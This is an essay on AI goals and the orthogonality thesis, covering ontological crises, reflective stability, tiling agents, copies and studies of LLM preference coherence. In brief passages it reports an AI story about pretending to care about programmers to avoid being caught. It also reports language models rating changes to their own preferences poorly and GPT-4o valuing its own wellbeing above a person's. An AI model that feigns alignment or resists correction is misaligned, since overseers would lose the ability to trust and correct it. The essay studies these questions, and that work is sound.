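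If the agent gives up completeness, it can keep the weaker symmetry, which requires that rearranging two outcomes in the same way doesn't change how they compare. In the endless row, this applies even to rearrangements that move everyone. Suppose only the even-numbered people are happy in one world, and only the odd-numbered people in another. Swapping person 1 with person 2, person 3 with person 4, and so on turns each world into the other, so the agent can't prefer either. The same holds if we make person 1 unhappy in the second world, because we can then swap person 2 with person 3, person 4 with person 5, and so on. If the agent were indifferent in both comparisons, it would have to be indifferent to person 1's happiness, which violates Strong Pareto. So it must have a preferential gap in at least one of them, like the agent choosing between the egg and the album.

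The philosopher Amanda Askell argued in her 2018 dissertation that such gaps are everywhere among infinite worlds. Economists also use incomplete rules, such as the overtaking criterion, which prefers one future to another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) proved in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* that no utility function agrees with all of this rule's comparisons, so assigning numbers to futures wouldn't make the rule easier to apply. A capable agent can have gaps in its preferences, so it could care about infinitely many people by following an incomplete rule like this one.

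The agent might rarely encounter these gaps. A finite world has none of this kind, and even in an infinite world the agent may be able to affect only finitely many people. It can then add up those people's gains and losses and ignore everyone else, whose lives are the same whatever it does. It needs a further rule only for actions that might affect infinitely many people.

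## What happens to a goal when its object turns out not to exist?

An agent may want something that doesn't exist. Geraschenko's list of questions includes a phlogiston maximiser. A powerful agent would soon learn that burning things don't give off phlogiston. Geraschenko also asked whether a paperclip maximiser might loosen its definition of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can hold papers together.

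Both cases concern an agent's ontology, the kinds of things its world-model says exist. An agent's goal usually refers to these things, so a new model can leave the goal without a clear meaning. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The paper's example is an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, it has no obvious way to judge whether it is succeeding.

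Goals about the agent's own sensory inputs avoid the problem, because those inputs stay the same when the agent's model of the world changes. But people who build a machine to make diamonds don't want one that holds pictures of diamonds up to its own camera.

### Wanting phlogiston in a world without it

Yudkowsky referred Geraschenko to a thought experiment in the tutorial *ontology identification* to explain why he gave paperclips and phlogiston the same answer. Programmers who know about atoms, but not about nuclei or quantum physics, build a machine to make diamonds. Its utility function counts the carbon atoms in its model of the world that are bonded to four other carbon atoms, treating carbon atoms as basic objects. Then the machine discovers nuclei. Its new model contains no basic carbon atoms, so the function returns 0 whatever the machine does.

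The machine still has the same utility function, so it acts on the tiny remaining probability that basic carbon atoms exist, perhaps because its universe is a simulation on a computer built from them.

A phlogiston maximiser would be in the same position. Suppose it gives phlogiston a one-in-a-million chance of existing. If phlogiston exists, plan A will yield 1,000 units and plan B will yield 10. If it doesn't, both will yield nothing. Plan A has an expected utility of 0.001 and plan B has 0.00001, so the agent chooses plan A, just as it would if it were sure that phlogiston existed. A bounded utility function wouldn't stop it from pursuing this remote possibility, because it values nothing else. Its options would all tie only if it gave phlogiston a probability of exactly zero.

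An agent whose final goal is to get phlogiston isn't deluded, since it can predict fires as well as any chemist. It may gather a lot of energy and equipment for its search. It will almost certainly never find any phlogiston, but neither would an equally capable agent that aliens had offered to pay for each unit. Wanting phlogiston for its own sake doesn't make the search any harder, so Yudkowsky is right that the case doesn't refute even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis.

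But the goal can easily lose its influence on the agent's behaviour if the agent wants anything else. Suppose it also values each paperclip at a thousandth of a unit of phlogiston. Making 100 paperclips is then worth 0.1, a hundred times as much as plan A. The agent would look like a paperclip maximiser to an observer, although it still values phlogiston far more.

### Translating a goal into a new model

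An agent could instead try to carry its goal over to the new model. De Blanc proposed a method for doing this in simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent observes something that depends on that state. One table gives the probability of each change of state, and another gives the probability of each observation.

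In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four cells. It can move left or right, and stays put if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

The method has three steps:

1. Choose a map φ that translates each new state into old ones. It can spread a new state over several old states, giving each a probability.
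2. Choose a second map that translates old states into new ones, and adjust both maps until each model can imitate the other as closely as possible.
3. Give each new state the expected utility of the old states that φ assigns to it. If φ gives each new state a single old one, this is just U(φ(s)), where U is the old utility function and s the new state.

To illustrate the second step, suppose the agent is in the fifth cell of the new corridor and moves left. In the new model, it reaches the fourth cell. To imitate this with the old model, we translate the fifth new cell into the fourth old one, move left to the third old cell, and translate back. With de Blanc's best pair of maps, we end up in the fourth new cell with probability of about 0.72 and in the third with about 0.28. He measures each mismatch using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution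 approximates another, and looks for the maps with the smallest total mismatch across both movements and observations.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still stand at the right end, as most people would expect. But if it had wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, it would now give half the value to a cell that didn't exist in its old model.

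de Blanc presents the method as a first attempt that is too slow for large models. His program also stopped at several different pairs of maps depending on where it started, and he reports the best result of ten runs. That is a problem with the search, since one pair may still be better than all the others. In other cases, though, two translations can fit equally well.

Suppose an agent's model of the world contains two rooms, A and B, that look exactly alike, and the agent can only walk from one to the other. It wants to be in room A. Its new model also has two rooms that look alike, called 1 and 2. We can translate room 1 as A and room 2 as B, or the other way round, and both translations are perfect. The first makes the agent want to be in room 1, and the second makes it want to be in room 2. The agent might break the tie by remembering where it started, but de Blanc's method compares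 only the models.

### Where symmetry comes in

de Blanc requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how we label their states. He also requires that, if the models have exactly the same structure, the translation should match their states one to one. In the example of the two rooms, no translation can do both. If labels don't matter, the method has to treat rooms 1 and 2 alike. Each then counts as half A and half B, both have a value of one half, and the agent no longer cares where it is.

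In general, if swapping two states leaves everything in the new model unchanged, a translation that ignores labels must give both states equal value. This is the same invariance requirement, u(gx) = u(x), but here it comes from the model rather than from a view about what matters.

The man who wanted to keep his particular atoms shows how this could remove a real goal. In his old model, having atom A in his body and atom B outside is a different state from the reverse. If his new model represents only that one carbon atom is inside and another is outside, the two old states become one, so he can't prefer one to the other.

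This is the best support so far for Geraschenko's guess that understanding symmetry removes goals, but it doesn't extend to the symmetries that would exclude favouritism or the Tuesday goal. Ann and Bob are distinct in an accurate model, and so are Tuesday and Wednesday, so an agent can go on treating them differently.

### Does a goal have to make sense in fundamental physics?

The physicist Max Tegmark thinks that better physics threatens far more goals than this. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance, but when it fully understands human consciousness, it discovers that there are no souls. He suggests that the same could happen to a goal such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life.

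According to Tegmark, a well-defined goal would specify how every particle in the universe should be arranged at the end of time, leaving quantum effects aside. But time may have no definite end, and an arrangement the AI achieves earlier usually won't last. The number of possible arrangements is also greater than a googolplex (a 1 followed by 10^100 zeros), and most contain no stars, planets or people. Words like "happy" and "good" come from human evolution, so a superintelligence might not be able to define them rigorously for all these arrangements.

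Some quantities seem definable in physics. Tegmark lists the universe's computing capacity, the AI's ability to predict the future, and the amount of consciousness, if one theory of consciousness is right. None looks like a good thing to maximise without limit. More consciousness, for example, could mean ten billion people in unbearable suffering instead of nine billion happy ones. He concludes that we have yet to find a final goal that is both definable and desirable.

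But Tegmark's list also includes the fraction of matter in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli* bacteria. If we can define a bacterium in terms of particles, we can surely define a paperclip. His argument is therefore a bigger problem for people who want to build a benevolent AI than for the claim that a paperclip maximiser is possible.

In an email that Tegmark (2014) posted online, Yudkowsky replied that a utility function only has to assign numbers to the agent's models of reality in a way that lets the agent estimate expected utilities. This requirement rules out most utility functions, which are chaotic and uninteresting, but not one that rewards making paperclips. The AI that wants to save souls would probably base most of its actions on unlikely scenarios in which hidden souls exist, and it would behave strangely, but its goal would be stable.

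Tegmark also thought that an AI might understand its goal and then reject it, as people reject the "goal" of their genes when they use contraceptives. Yudkowsky replied that people never had the goal of spreading their genes. Evolution gave them other desires, such as a desire for sex, and contraceptives don't conflict with those. This seems right, so the example doesn't show an agent abandoning something it wanted.

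They agreed that carrying human values through such changes is a hard problem. Yudkowsky was encouraged that people learned that brains consist of neurons and still knew what happiness is. The commenter Wei Dai doubted that people have any general ability to do this. Tegmark added that the corridor arguably has one best answer, but that there may be no real solution when an agent's whole worldview collapses.

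Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, examines Tegmark's argument and three other criticisms of the orthogonality thesis and related predictions about AI goals. He finds the criticisms "far from conclusive", but thinks they justify some caution about those predictions.

### Rescuing a goal

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends that when something we value turns out to consist of something else, we should by default value what it consists of instead. Suppose people valued warmth in the world for its own sake and then learned that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no basic heat, or they could accept that this motion is heat and go on preferring warm summers to cold winters.

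An agent that stops valuing warmth and one that values the motion of particles are both coherent, and neither wants to become the other. Arbital therefore concedes that a confused agent can't decide which to become just by wanting to be coherent. Its recommendation appeals instead to people who are undecided and would rather not end up valuing nothing.

If a false theory shaped an agent's goal, the agent can also return to what it valued before it accepted the theory. Suppose someone came to believe that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid was what made warmth good. After learning that caloric does not exist, they could look for whatever is most like it, perhaps electricity. Or they could start again from the liking for warmth that they had before they heard of caloric.

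A phlogiston maximiser could likewise give up or look for a substitute. Joseph Priestley called oxygen "dephlogisticated air", so the agent might remove as much oxygen from the air as possible. It might equally stockpile fuel, because chemists thought fuel was rich in phlogiston. These projects are very different, and nothing in the original goal favours either. An agent that first wanted phlogiston because it liked fire could go back to wanting fire, but one that wanted phlogiston for its own sake from the start has no earlier goal to return to.

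Even a successful rescue can leave questions open. Once a diamond maximiser knows about nuclei, it has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 atoms form the same bonds as ordinary carbon atoms but have two extra neutrons. The tutorial compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities of people but not others. Even a clear understanding of chimpanzees' brains may not answer that question. *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* suggests that people's values have gaps like this even within their everyday picture of the world.

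### Does this make goals depend on intelligence?

Taylor considers ontological change a reason to reject the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She argues that more intelligent agents have more realistic ontologies and that a utility function is easiest to state in terms of some ontology, so she expects goals to vary with intelligence. She finds de Blanc's solution and others like it unsatisfying, and suspects that carrying an old goal into a new ontology always distorts it in unnatural ways. Paperclips, for example, seem natural to care about at roughly human intelligence, but less natural above it. She says she would change her mind if someone found a satisfactory solution.

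But an agent that aliens pay to make paperclips also has to identify paperclips in its new model of the world, so most of the difficulty Taylor describes affects it as much as a paperclip maximiser. In unclear cases, the hired agent can ask the aliens whether they will pay for, say, a clip that works by static electricity, while the paperclip maximiser has nobody to ask and no fact about the world that settles the question. It can still choose an answer arbitrarily, and it would remain very effective at making things that are more or less paperclips.

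An agent might not have to translate its goal each time its theory of physics changes. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* observes that a realistic agent would have a model with several levels. It would think about wings when designing aircraft and about atoms when doing chemistry. If its goal refers to the higher level, a discovery about quarks may not affect the goal. The page expresses the hope that the best model of the world would already contain diamond as a natural category, which a utility function could then refer to. But when the page was written, nobody had a formal theory of how to reason with multi-level models.

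One commenter on the page objects that the problem comes mostly from the artificial example, in which programmers write a definition of diamond directly into the machine's model. An AI that learned a concept from experience could presumably use the same process to determine what the concept refers to under a new theory. This is plausible for ordinary objects, but learning alone won't settle cases like carbon-14.

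### Values without complete worlds

The AI researcher Abram Demski thinks the difficulty comes partly from a mistaken picture of utility. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he criticises a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent assigns a number to each complete physical configuration of the universe, and a computer program could calculate that number. If the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must contain a beauty detector that works on quarks.

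This view also excludes some simple goals. Suppose you get 10 units of utility if you ever press a certain button, and −10 if you never do. A program can search through the history of the world and return 10 when it finds the day you pressed the button. But if you never press it, the program searches forever and never returns −10. No program can compute this utility function for every complete history.

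Demski prefers a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. It assigns values to events, such as "there is a box of paperclips here", and doesn't assume that complete worlds exist. An agent with the button only needs to assign a probability to ever pressing it. If that probability is 0.9, the agent's expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Pressing the button now raises this to 10.

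The values of events must fit together. For any events E and F,

V(E) = P(F given E) × V(E and F) + P(not F given E) × V(E and not F).

Let E be "there is a box of paperclips here" and F be "matter consists of quantum fields". Suppose an agent values E at 10 and thinks F has a 50% chance of being true. It could value E at 10 whether or not F is true, or it could value E at 0 if F is true and at 20 if it isn't, since the average is still 10. If the agent then learns that F is true, it still wants paperclips in the first case but not in the second.

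An agent can therefore keep its goal without translating it into particles, but the theory doesn't require it to. In a review below the essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that the problem with ontology is real, but thinks the theory offers at best a hint of a solution, because Demski doesn't specify the language in which the agent describes events or how it revises the values it assigns to them. She says another approach, infra-Bayesian physicalism, solves the problem with some caveats and still uses a utility function.

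### Which goals survive

How much of a goal survives depends on what the new model puts in place of the old object:

| Final goal | What the agent learns | What becomes of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| A warm world | Heat is the disordered motion of particles | The agent can restate it |
| As many diamonds as possible | Carbon atoms can have different numbers of neutrons | The agent can restate it, but has to decide about carbon-14 |
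| The welfare of persons | Minds consist of parts, and chimpanzees have some of them | It is underspecified until the agent decides which parts matter |
| Keeping particular atoms | Atoms of the same kind are interchangeable | It is lost, unless the agent finds another difference to care about |
| As much phlogiston as possible | Burning things don't give off any such substance | It is lost in every likely world, though the agent can still act on unlikely ones |

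The last two goals depend on a false belief about the world, so even a highly skilled agent can't recover what it originally wanted. Most paperclip-like goals don't depend on such a belief.

A change of ontology also can't favour a benevolent goal over its opposite. De Blanc's method translates a utility function in a way that depends only on the two models, so if it turns U into V, it turns −U into −V. An agent that wants people to be happy and one that wants them to be miserable both need to find people and happiness in their new physics, and if one can do this, the other can too.

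## Which goals do not survive self-modification or copying?

An agent can also lose a goal by changing itself. A computer program can edit its own code, build a more capable successor or run several copies of itself, and the resulting systems need not have the same goal as the original. A goal is reflectively stable if an agent that has it and can rewrite itself would choose to keep it.

### Why most agents would keep their goals

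In a thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people because he judges it by what he wants now. Likewise, an agent that could replace its utility function U with another would choose the option it expects to score higher under U, which is usually to keep U.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a superintelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't work out that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that switched would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a goal that was worthier by some deeper measure.

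According to Arbital, this reasoning doesn't protect beliefs the way it protects goals. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green would judge a future self who thinks it is blue to be probably wrong. But it also expects what a camera shows to depend on the sky's actual colour, so it has a reason to look and revise its belief. An agent that wants paperclips has no such reason to base its future goals on what a camera shows, because that wouldn't lead to more paperclips.

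Omohundro (2008) expected almost all self-improving systems to protect their utility functions, but also discussed exceptions that would want to modify them. Such exceptions are possible because the Gandhi argument works only if the agent can foresee what the change will do, other agents do not treat it differently because of its goal, the goal is not about the agent's own mind, and a system with the same code wants the same thing.

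### Staying the same while becoming more powerful

Even where these assumptions hold, Geraschenko's rejoinder still applies. An agent may want to keep its goal but be unable to become arbitrarily powerful while keeping it. Keeping circular preferences can keep an agent weak, so for any other goal we need a separate reason to think that keeping it wouldn't limit the agent's power.

In comments on Arbital, Christiano suggested some ways that an agent's goal might make it less efficient. A powerful agent may contain many internal processes, some of them better at spreading themselves than at serving the agent's goal, and it would have to keep suppressing these. An agent that didn't mind what it ended up wanting could avoid that effort. Or the best learning algorithms might work only for goals about sensory input, so that pointing them at anything else would use up a constant fraction of the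 agent's resources. Complex goals might also take slightly more resources than simple ones, because the agent has to store and consult them.

Yudkowsky asked whether the orthogonality thesis would count as true if a paperclip maximiser could be 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and have about equal technology. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the gap shrinks towards zero as agents become more sophisticated, but he didn't think a small gap would be catastrophic. If two projects compete and luck typically doubles or halves each one's productivity, a project with a 5% handicap still ends up more productive about 48% of the time.

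### Agents that approve their successors

An agent that wants to keep its goal also has to know whether it can trust a planned successor to pursue that goal. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in work on "tiling agents", so called because each agent builds another of the same pattern, like tiles across a floor.

In a simple version, the agent reasons in a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. It takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action is good, meaning that the action serves the agent's goal. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. If it could check all the successor's actions in advance, it wouldn't need a successor. It knows only that the successor's actions will be ones that T proves are good. To approve the successor, it therefore has to prove that whenever T proves an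 action is good, the action really is good.

This looks harmless, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 stands in the way. If T is strong enough to do arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only for statements φ that it can prove anyway. The proof runs as follows:

1. Construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then φ".
2. If T proves L, it can also prove that it has done so, and L then gives it φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
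3. Suppose T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Joining this to step 2, T proves "if T proves L, then φ". But that is L, so T has now proved L.
4. T can verify that it has proved L, so by L it proves φ.

If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove every statement, including false ones about how to get more paperclips. The agent can safely trust the proofs of a successor that uses a suitably weaker system. But that successor can trust only one that uses a still weaker system, so each generation loses some reasoning power.

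Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways around the obstacle, and later researchers studied agents that assign probabilities to mathematical statements instead of relying on proof alone. According to Arbital, researchers had designed stable agents that could reason about themselves by early 2017, but the agents' computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements they considered. If a statement of length n took 2^(2^n) steps, a statement of length 5 would take about 4 billion steps, and one of length 10 would take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

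Löb's theorem and these designs don't involve any particular goal. The obstacle is the same whether "good" means that an action leads to more paperclips or that it makes people happier. Arbital concludes that someone who thinks every AI will end up valuing all sapient life has to claim that researchers can make these designs efficient for that goal but not for paperclips.

This partly answers Geraschenko, because it shows that the known difficulty in trusting a successor doesn't depend on what the agent wants. But the designs are far too slow to build, so they can't show that an efficient agent can keep any goal at all, and efficient versions might not work with every utility function. The designs also don't help an agent with circular preferences, which has no utility function to insert.

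### Wanting to be stupid

An intelligent agent whose final goal is to be stupid has a good reason to modify itself, and if it succeeds, it is no longer intelligent. An agent could similarly want to lack any ability that great intelligence requires, such as memory or planning. Häggström treats self-referential contradictions as one of four lines of attack on the orthogonality thesis and related predictions.

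When an agent that wants to be stupid should give up its intelligence depends on the details of its goal. An agent that wants to be stupid for as much of its existence as possible should start soon, but one that wants to be stupid on a single date a million years from now can stay intelligent until then. The first agent also has a problem, because once it is stupid it can't stop anyone from making it intelligent again.

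A commenter on *Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis*, a LessWrong essay, suggests that an agent whose values constrain its own design would still want to build a separate optimiser without those constraints. For example, an agent that wants to be stupid could build a guardian whose goal is to keep the first agent stupid. The guardian can have this goal however intelligent and powerful it is, because the goal is about another machine's mind.

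Some goals are about the agent's own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to become motivated by compassion. It will rewrite itself, and the new goal may then be stable.

### Does a world-model make every goal self-referential?

*Self-Reference Breaks the Orthogonality Thesis* tries to extend the exception to every powerful AI that acts on the physical world. Such an AI is an important part of the world, so its model of the world has to include the AI itself.

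The essay divides the AI into a world-model, a value function and a search for actions. The model improves by reducing its prediction errors, while the search tries to make the world score highly on the value function. If the model is much the cleverer of the two, it could reduce its errors by misleading the search into making its predictions come true. If the search is much the cleverer, it could tamper with the model. To prevent this, the value function has to include a rule against breaking the model, so not every value function is viable at high intelligence. (The author invites readers to wonder whether the whole piece is a joke.)

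One commenter replies that the AI doesn't need a separate rule, because making paperclips requires accurate beliefs about wire and factories, which already gives it an instrumental reason to keep its model in order. The same commenter objects that the essay treats the model and the values as rival agents inside the AI. Another commenter shows how odd this is with an example in which all the paperclips are to the left, but the model would make fewer errors if the AI went right. To steer the AI right, the model would have to invent a horde of zombies on the left while privately keeping track that there are none. It would need its own accurate model and its own way of choosing actions to do this, which would make it a second complete AI inside the first.

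The essay also confuses what the AI thinks about with what it wants. A paperclip maximiser has to think about itself to plan, but its goal, "as many paperclips as possible", doesn't refer to the agent. Armstrong's exception covers only goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, so it doesn't cover this one. Even if the essay were right, every goal would need the same extra rule, that the agent must not break its model. An agent could still want to make paperclips or to make people happy while following that rule.

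### Changing a goal to influence other agents

The Gandhi argument can also fail when other agents see what an agent wants and respond to it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) work through many such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

An agent can gain by its own standards from giving up its utility function U if other agents reward it for doing so. This requires that the agent cares how others treat it, and that they can observe its utility function at least in part. The agent may then be unable to get the same reward by keeping U and only changing its behaviour.

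We can add numbers to one of their examples, in which a paperclip maximiser makes a promise to Alice. If Alice is nice to the machine, it can make 100 paperclips. Being nice costs her $5, and the machine promises to pay her $10 afterwards, which will leave it with 10 fewer paperclips.

| | Alice is nice, the machine pays | Alice is nice, the machine doesn't pay | Alice isn't nice |
|---|---|---|---|
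| Alice's gain | $5 | −$5 | $0 |
| Paperclips | 90 | 100 | 0 |
| Machine's utility with a penalty of 50 for breaking promises | 90 | 50 | 0 |

Once Alice has been nice, the machine gets more paperclips by not paying. Alice foresees this, so she isn't nice and the machine gets nothing. If the machine first adds the penalty for not paying to its utility function, and lets Alice see this, it will prefer to pay. Alice then trusts it, and it makes 90 paperclips. Making the change therefore scores higher on its original utility function than not making it.

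The machine wouldn't make itself completely honest, though. Suppose it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave the castle alone if they know it is strong, destroy it if they know it is weak, and raid the fields if they don't know which it is. The machine loses 100 if the castle is destroyed and 20 if the fields are raided. If it can't lie, it will say so when the castle is strong, so attackers will infer from its silence that the castle is weak, and it will lose 50 on average. If everyone knows that it can lie, attackers will learn nothing from what it says, and it will lose 20.

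Häggström describes a more drastic case, in which a stronger AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser refuses, the kidnapper will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser obeys, the kidnapper will build and maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximiser obeys. Häggström notes that the threat works under the two classical theories of rational decision, causal and evidential, but apparently not under the newer functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were also settling what others predict it will do. A kidnapper who can read the maximiser's code and sees that it never gives in has no reason to threaten it.

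A series of changes can leave an agent worse off than it would ever have accepted in one step. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance, each giving half its weight to either product. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful third machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goal. Again we can supply numbers:

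| | War | Adopting the third machine's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 50 | 0 |
| Thumbtacks | 50 | 200 |
| Value by the original paperclip goal | 50 | 0 |
| Value by the alliance's goal | 50 | 100 |

Judged by the alliance's goal, the former paperclip maximiser should agree to the change, and it ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by refusing in advance any later change that would be a loss by its first goal. But its allies would then trust it less, because such a clause could make the shared goal easier to abandon.

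Miller and colleagues think that smarter agents will understand these strategies better, so what an agent wants will depend on its intelligence. They distinguish strong orthogonality, the claim that almost any goal and level of intelligence are compatible in every environment, from weak orthogonality, the claim that for almost any such pair there is some environment in which they are compatible. Their examples count only against strong orthogonality, because an agent that is by far the most powerful in its environment has no need to please anyone and can keep its goal. (Yudkowsky uses the terms "strong" and "weak" orthogonality differently.)

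Bostrom's thesis needs only the second claim, since it is about which agents are possible. The examples also don't favour one goal over another, because a stronger paperclip maximiser could give an ecosystem preserver the same ultimatum. And more intelligence won't always lead to more change. In the paper's opening story, the machine considers merely pretending to care about its programmers, but decides against it because, at its current level of intelligence, they would be too likely to catch it. A more intelligent machine might get away with pretending. An earlier draft, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), predicts that fierce competition would push agents towards similar utility functions, but that a former paperclip maximiser would probably still give paperclips some weight.

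### Selfish agents and their copies

A paperclip maximiser that copies itself gains an ally, because both copies rank outcomes by the total number of paperclips. Bostrom points out that software agents able to copy themselves need not put much instrumental value on preserving any particular body.

Copying is more of a problem for indexical goals, which refer to the agent's own place in the world, such as "my pleasure" or "paperclips near me". Suppose someone is about to copy a selfish agent and put the copies, Left and Right, in separate rooms. Each copy will have a button that gives it 1 unit of pleasure and reduces the other copy's pleasure by 10 units.

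| | Right doesn't press | Right presses |
|---|---|---|
| Left doesn't press | Left 0, Right 0 | Left −10, Right 1 |
| Left presses | Left 1, Right −10 | Left −9, Right −9 |

Each copy is better off by 1 if it presses its button, whatever the other does. If each considers only the effects of its own button, both press and end up at −9. The original can foresee this, and it prefers 0 to −9 whether it expects to become Left, Right or in some sense both. So before the copying, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that each copy will count the other's pleasure as much as its own. Pressing would then change the total by 1 − 10 = −9, so neither copy presses.

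This rule is anonymity applied only among the copies. The original gains nothing here by extending it to strangers, so the copies can treat everyone else as selfishly as before. If the original cared about only one of its future copies, say Left, it would bind only Right and let Left press.

The Gandhi argument doesn't show that selfishness survives copying, because the two copies want different things even though their code is identical. "My pleasure" means Left's pleasure to Left and Right's pleasure to Right. Similarly, a goal that refers to "now" changes as time passes. The agent that discounted hyperbolically by delay planned on day 0 to wait for the larger reward, but on day 10 it would take the smaller one. If it could rewrite itself on day 0, it would do better to give each date a fixed weight.

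A 2011 LessWrong post by Wei Dai describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent cares only about its own perceptions. The second has a fixed utility function over whole worlds that includes a detailed description of itself. The third starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Dai pointed out that the first and third are not stable under reflection, and illustrated this with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the agent would want to be one that pays, because that is worth $4,950 on average. After tails, an agent of the first or third kind has nothing to gain by paying.

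The second kind of agent is stable, but its goal is no longer indexical. If its description fits both copies, each will care about both. If it includes a serial number that only Left has, Right will sacrifice its own pleasure for Left's. An agent can therefore keep a goal that favours one particular individual, even though anonymity forbids such goals. Dai didn't think people could have started out as this kind of agent, since we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves in our brains.

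### Has the goal changed, or only the policy?

The original could also protect its copies by locking both buttons, without changing their goal. We can tell the two methods apart by offering each copy a pill that removes whatever stops it from pressing its button. If the original only locked the buttons, Left will take the pill, because it still wants its extra unit. If the original changed what the copies want, Left will refuse, like Gandhi, because it can foresee that its selfish successor would harm Right.

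In the symmetrical case, the copies may not need either method. They run the same code in the same situation, so each could reason that the other will do whatever it does. Each then compares 0 if neither presses with −9 if both do, and leaves the button alone, though it is still selfish. But suppose that a coin toss after the copying gives only one copy a button. That copy knows that pressing will bring it 1 and that the other copy cannot press. The original, with an even chance of being either copy, would value that press at (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5 and would want to prevent it. A selfish agent that reconsiders after learning which copy it is will therefore abandon the original's plan unless something binds it to that plan.

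Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed in 2009, avoids the problem by having an agent choose a policy for all situations in advance and carry it out whatever it later learns, so it never has to rewrite its goal. But Dai observed in 2023 that the theory achieves this partly by assuming a utility function over whole worlds, which excludes indexical values. People seem to have such values, and he considered it an open question what to do about them.

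## Do AI systems become more coherent as they become more capable?

Most of the arguments so far assume that powerful agents are close to coherent, and Grace expects agents to become more coherent because incoherence wastes effort. Since 2025, researchers have tested this assumption on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models write by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).

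We can ask whether more capable models have more coherent preferences, and whether their preferences become more alike and, if so, why. The first two questions are independent, because two models could share the same circular preferences, and two perfectly coherent models could have opposite ones.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

The best-known evidence that coherence rises with capability comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which outcome in a pair they preferred, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

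Next, they looked for the utility function that best fitted these frequencies. In their version, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The model then prefers x to y with probability

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The averages form a single ranking. So if the formula also predicts choices that the researchers left out of the fitting, the model's preferences are close to transitive.

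Larger models did better on every measure of this kind. For the largest models, the chance of a circular preference among three randomly drawn outcomes fell below 1%, compared with the 25% expected from a model that tossed a coin for each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility, even when they had to work out the probabilities themselves.

The team also asked models how they would value a future in which one of their preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the lower it rated reversals of its strong preferences, just as Gandhi objects to the pill. These were answers to hypothetical questions, though, and no model was resisting a real change.

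Some of the preferences were disturbing. The choices made by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones, and that its own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's. Its preferences fitted a utility function well, but they violated anonymity.

The researchers inferred this exchange rate, rather than asking GPT-4o for it, by fitting a curve of the form U(N) = a ln N + b to its utilities for N lives in each country and comparing the curves. Because utility rises only with the logarithm of N, a modest difference in utility between two curves corresponds to a large difference in the number of lives.

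### Rewording as a symmetry

Rewording a question, for example by reversing the order of two options, doesn't change the outcomes being compared. It is therefore a symmetry, but it acts on descriptions of outcomes rather than on the outcomes themselves. All the descriptions of one outcome form an orbit, and an agent whose preferences are about outcomes has to value every description in the orbit equally.

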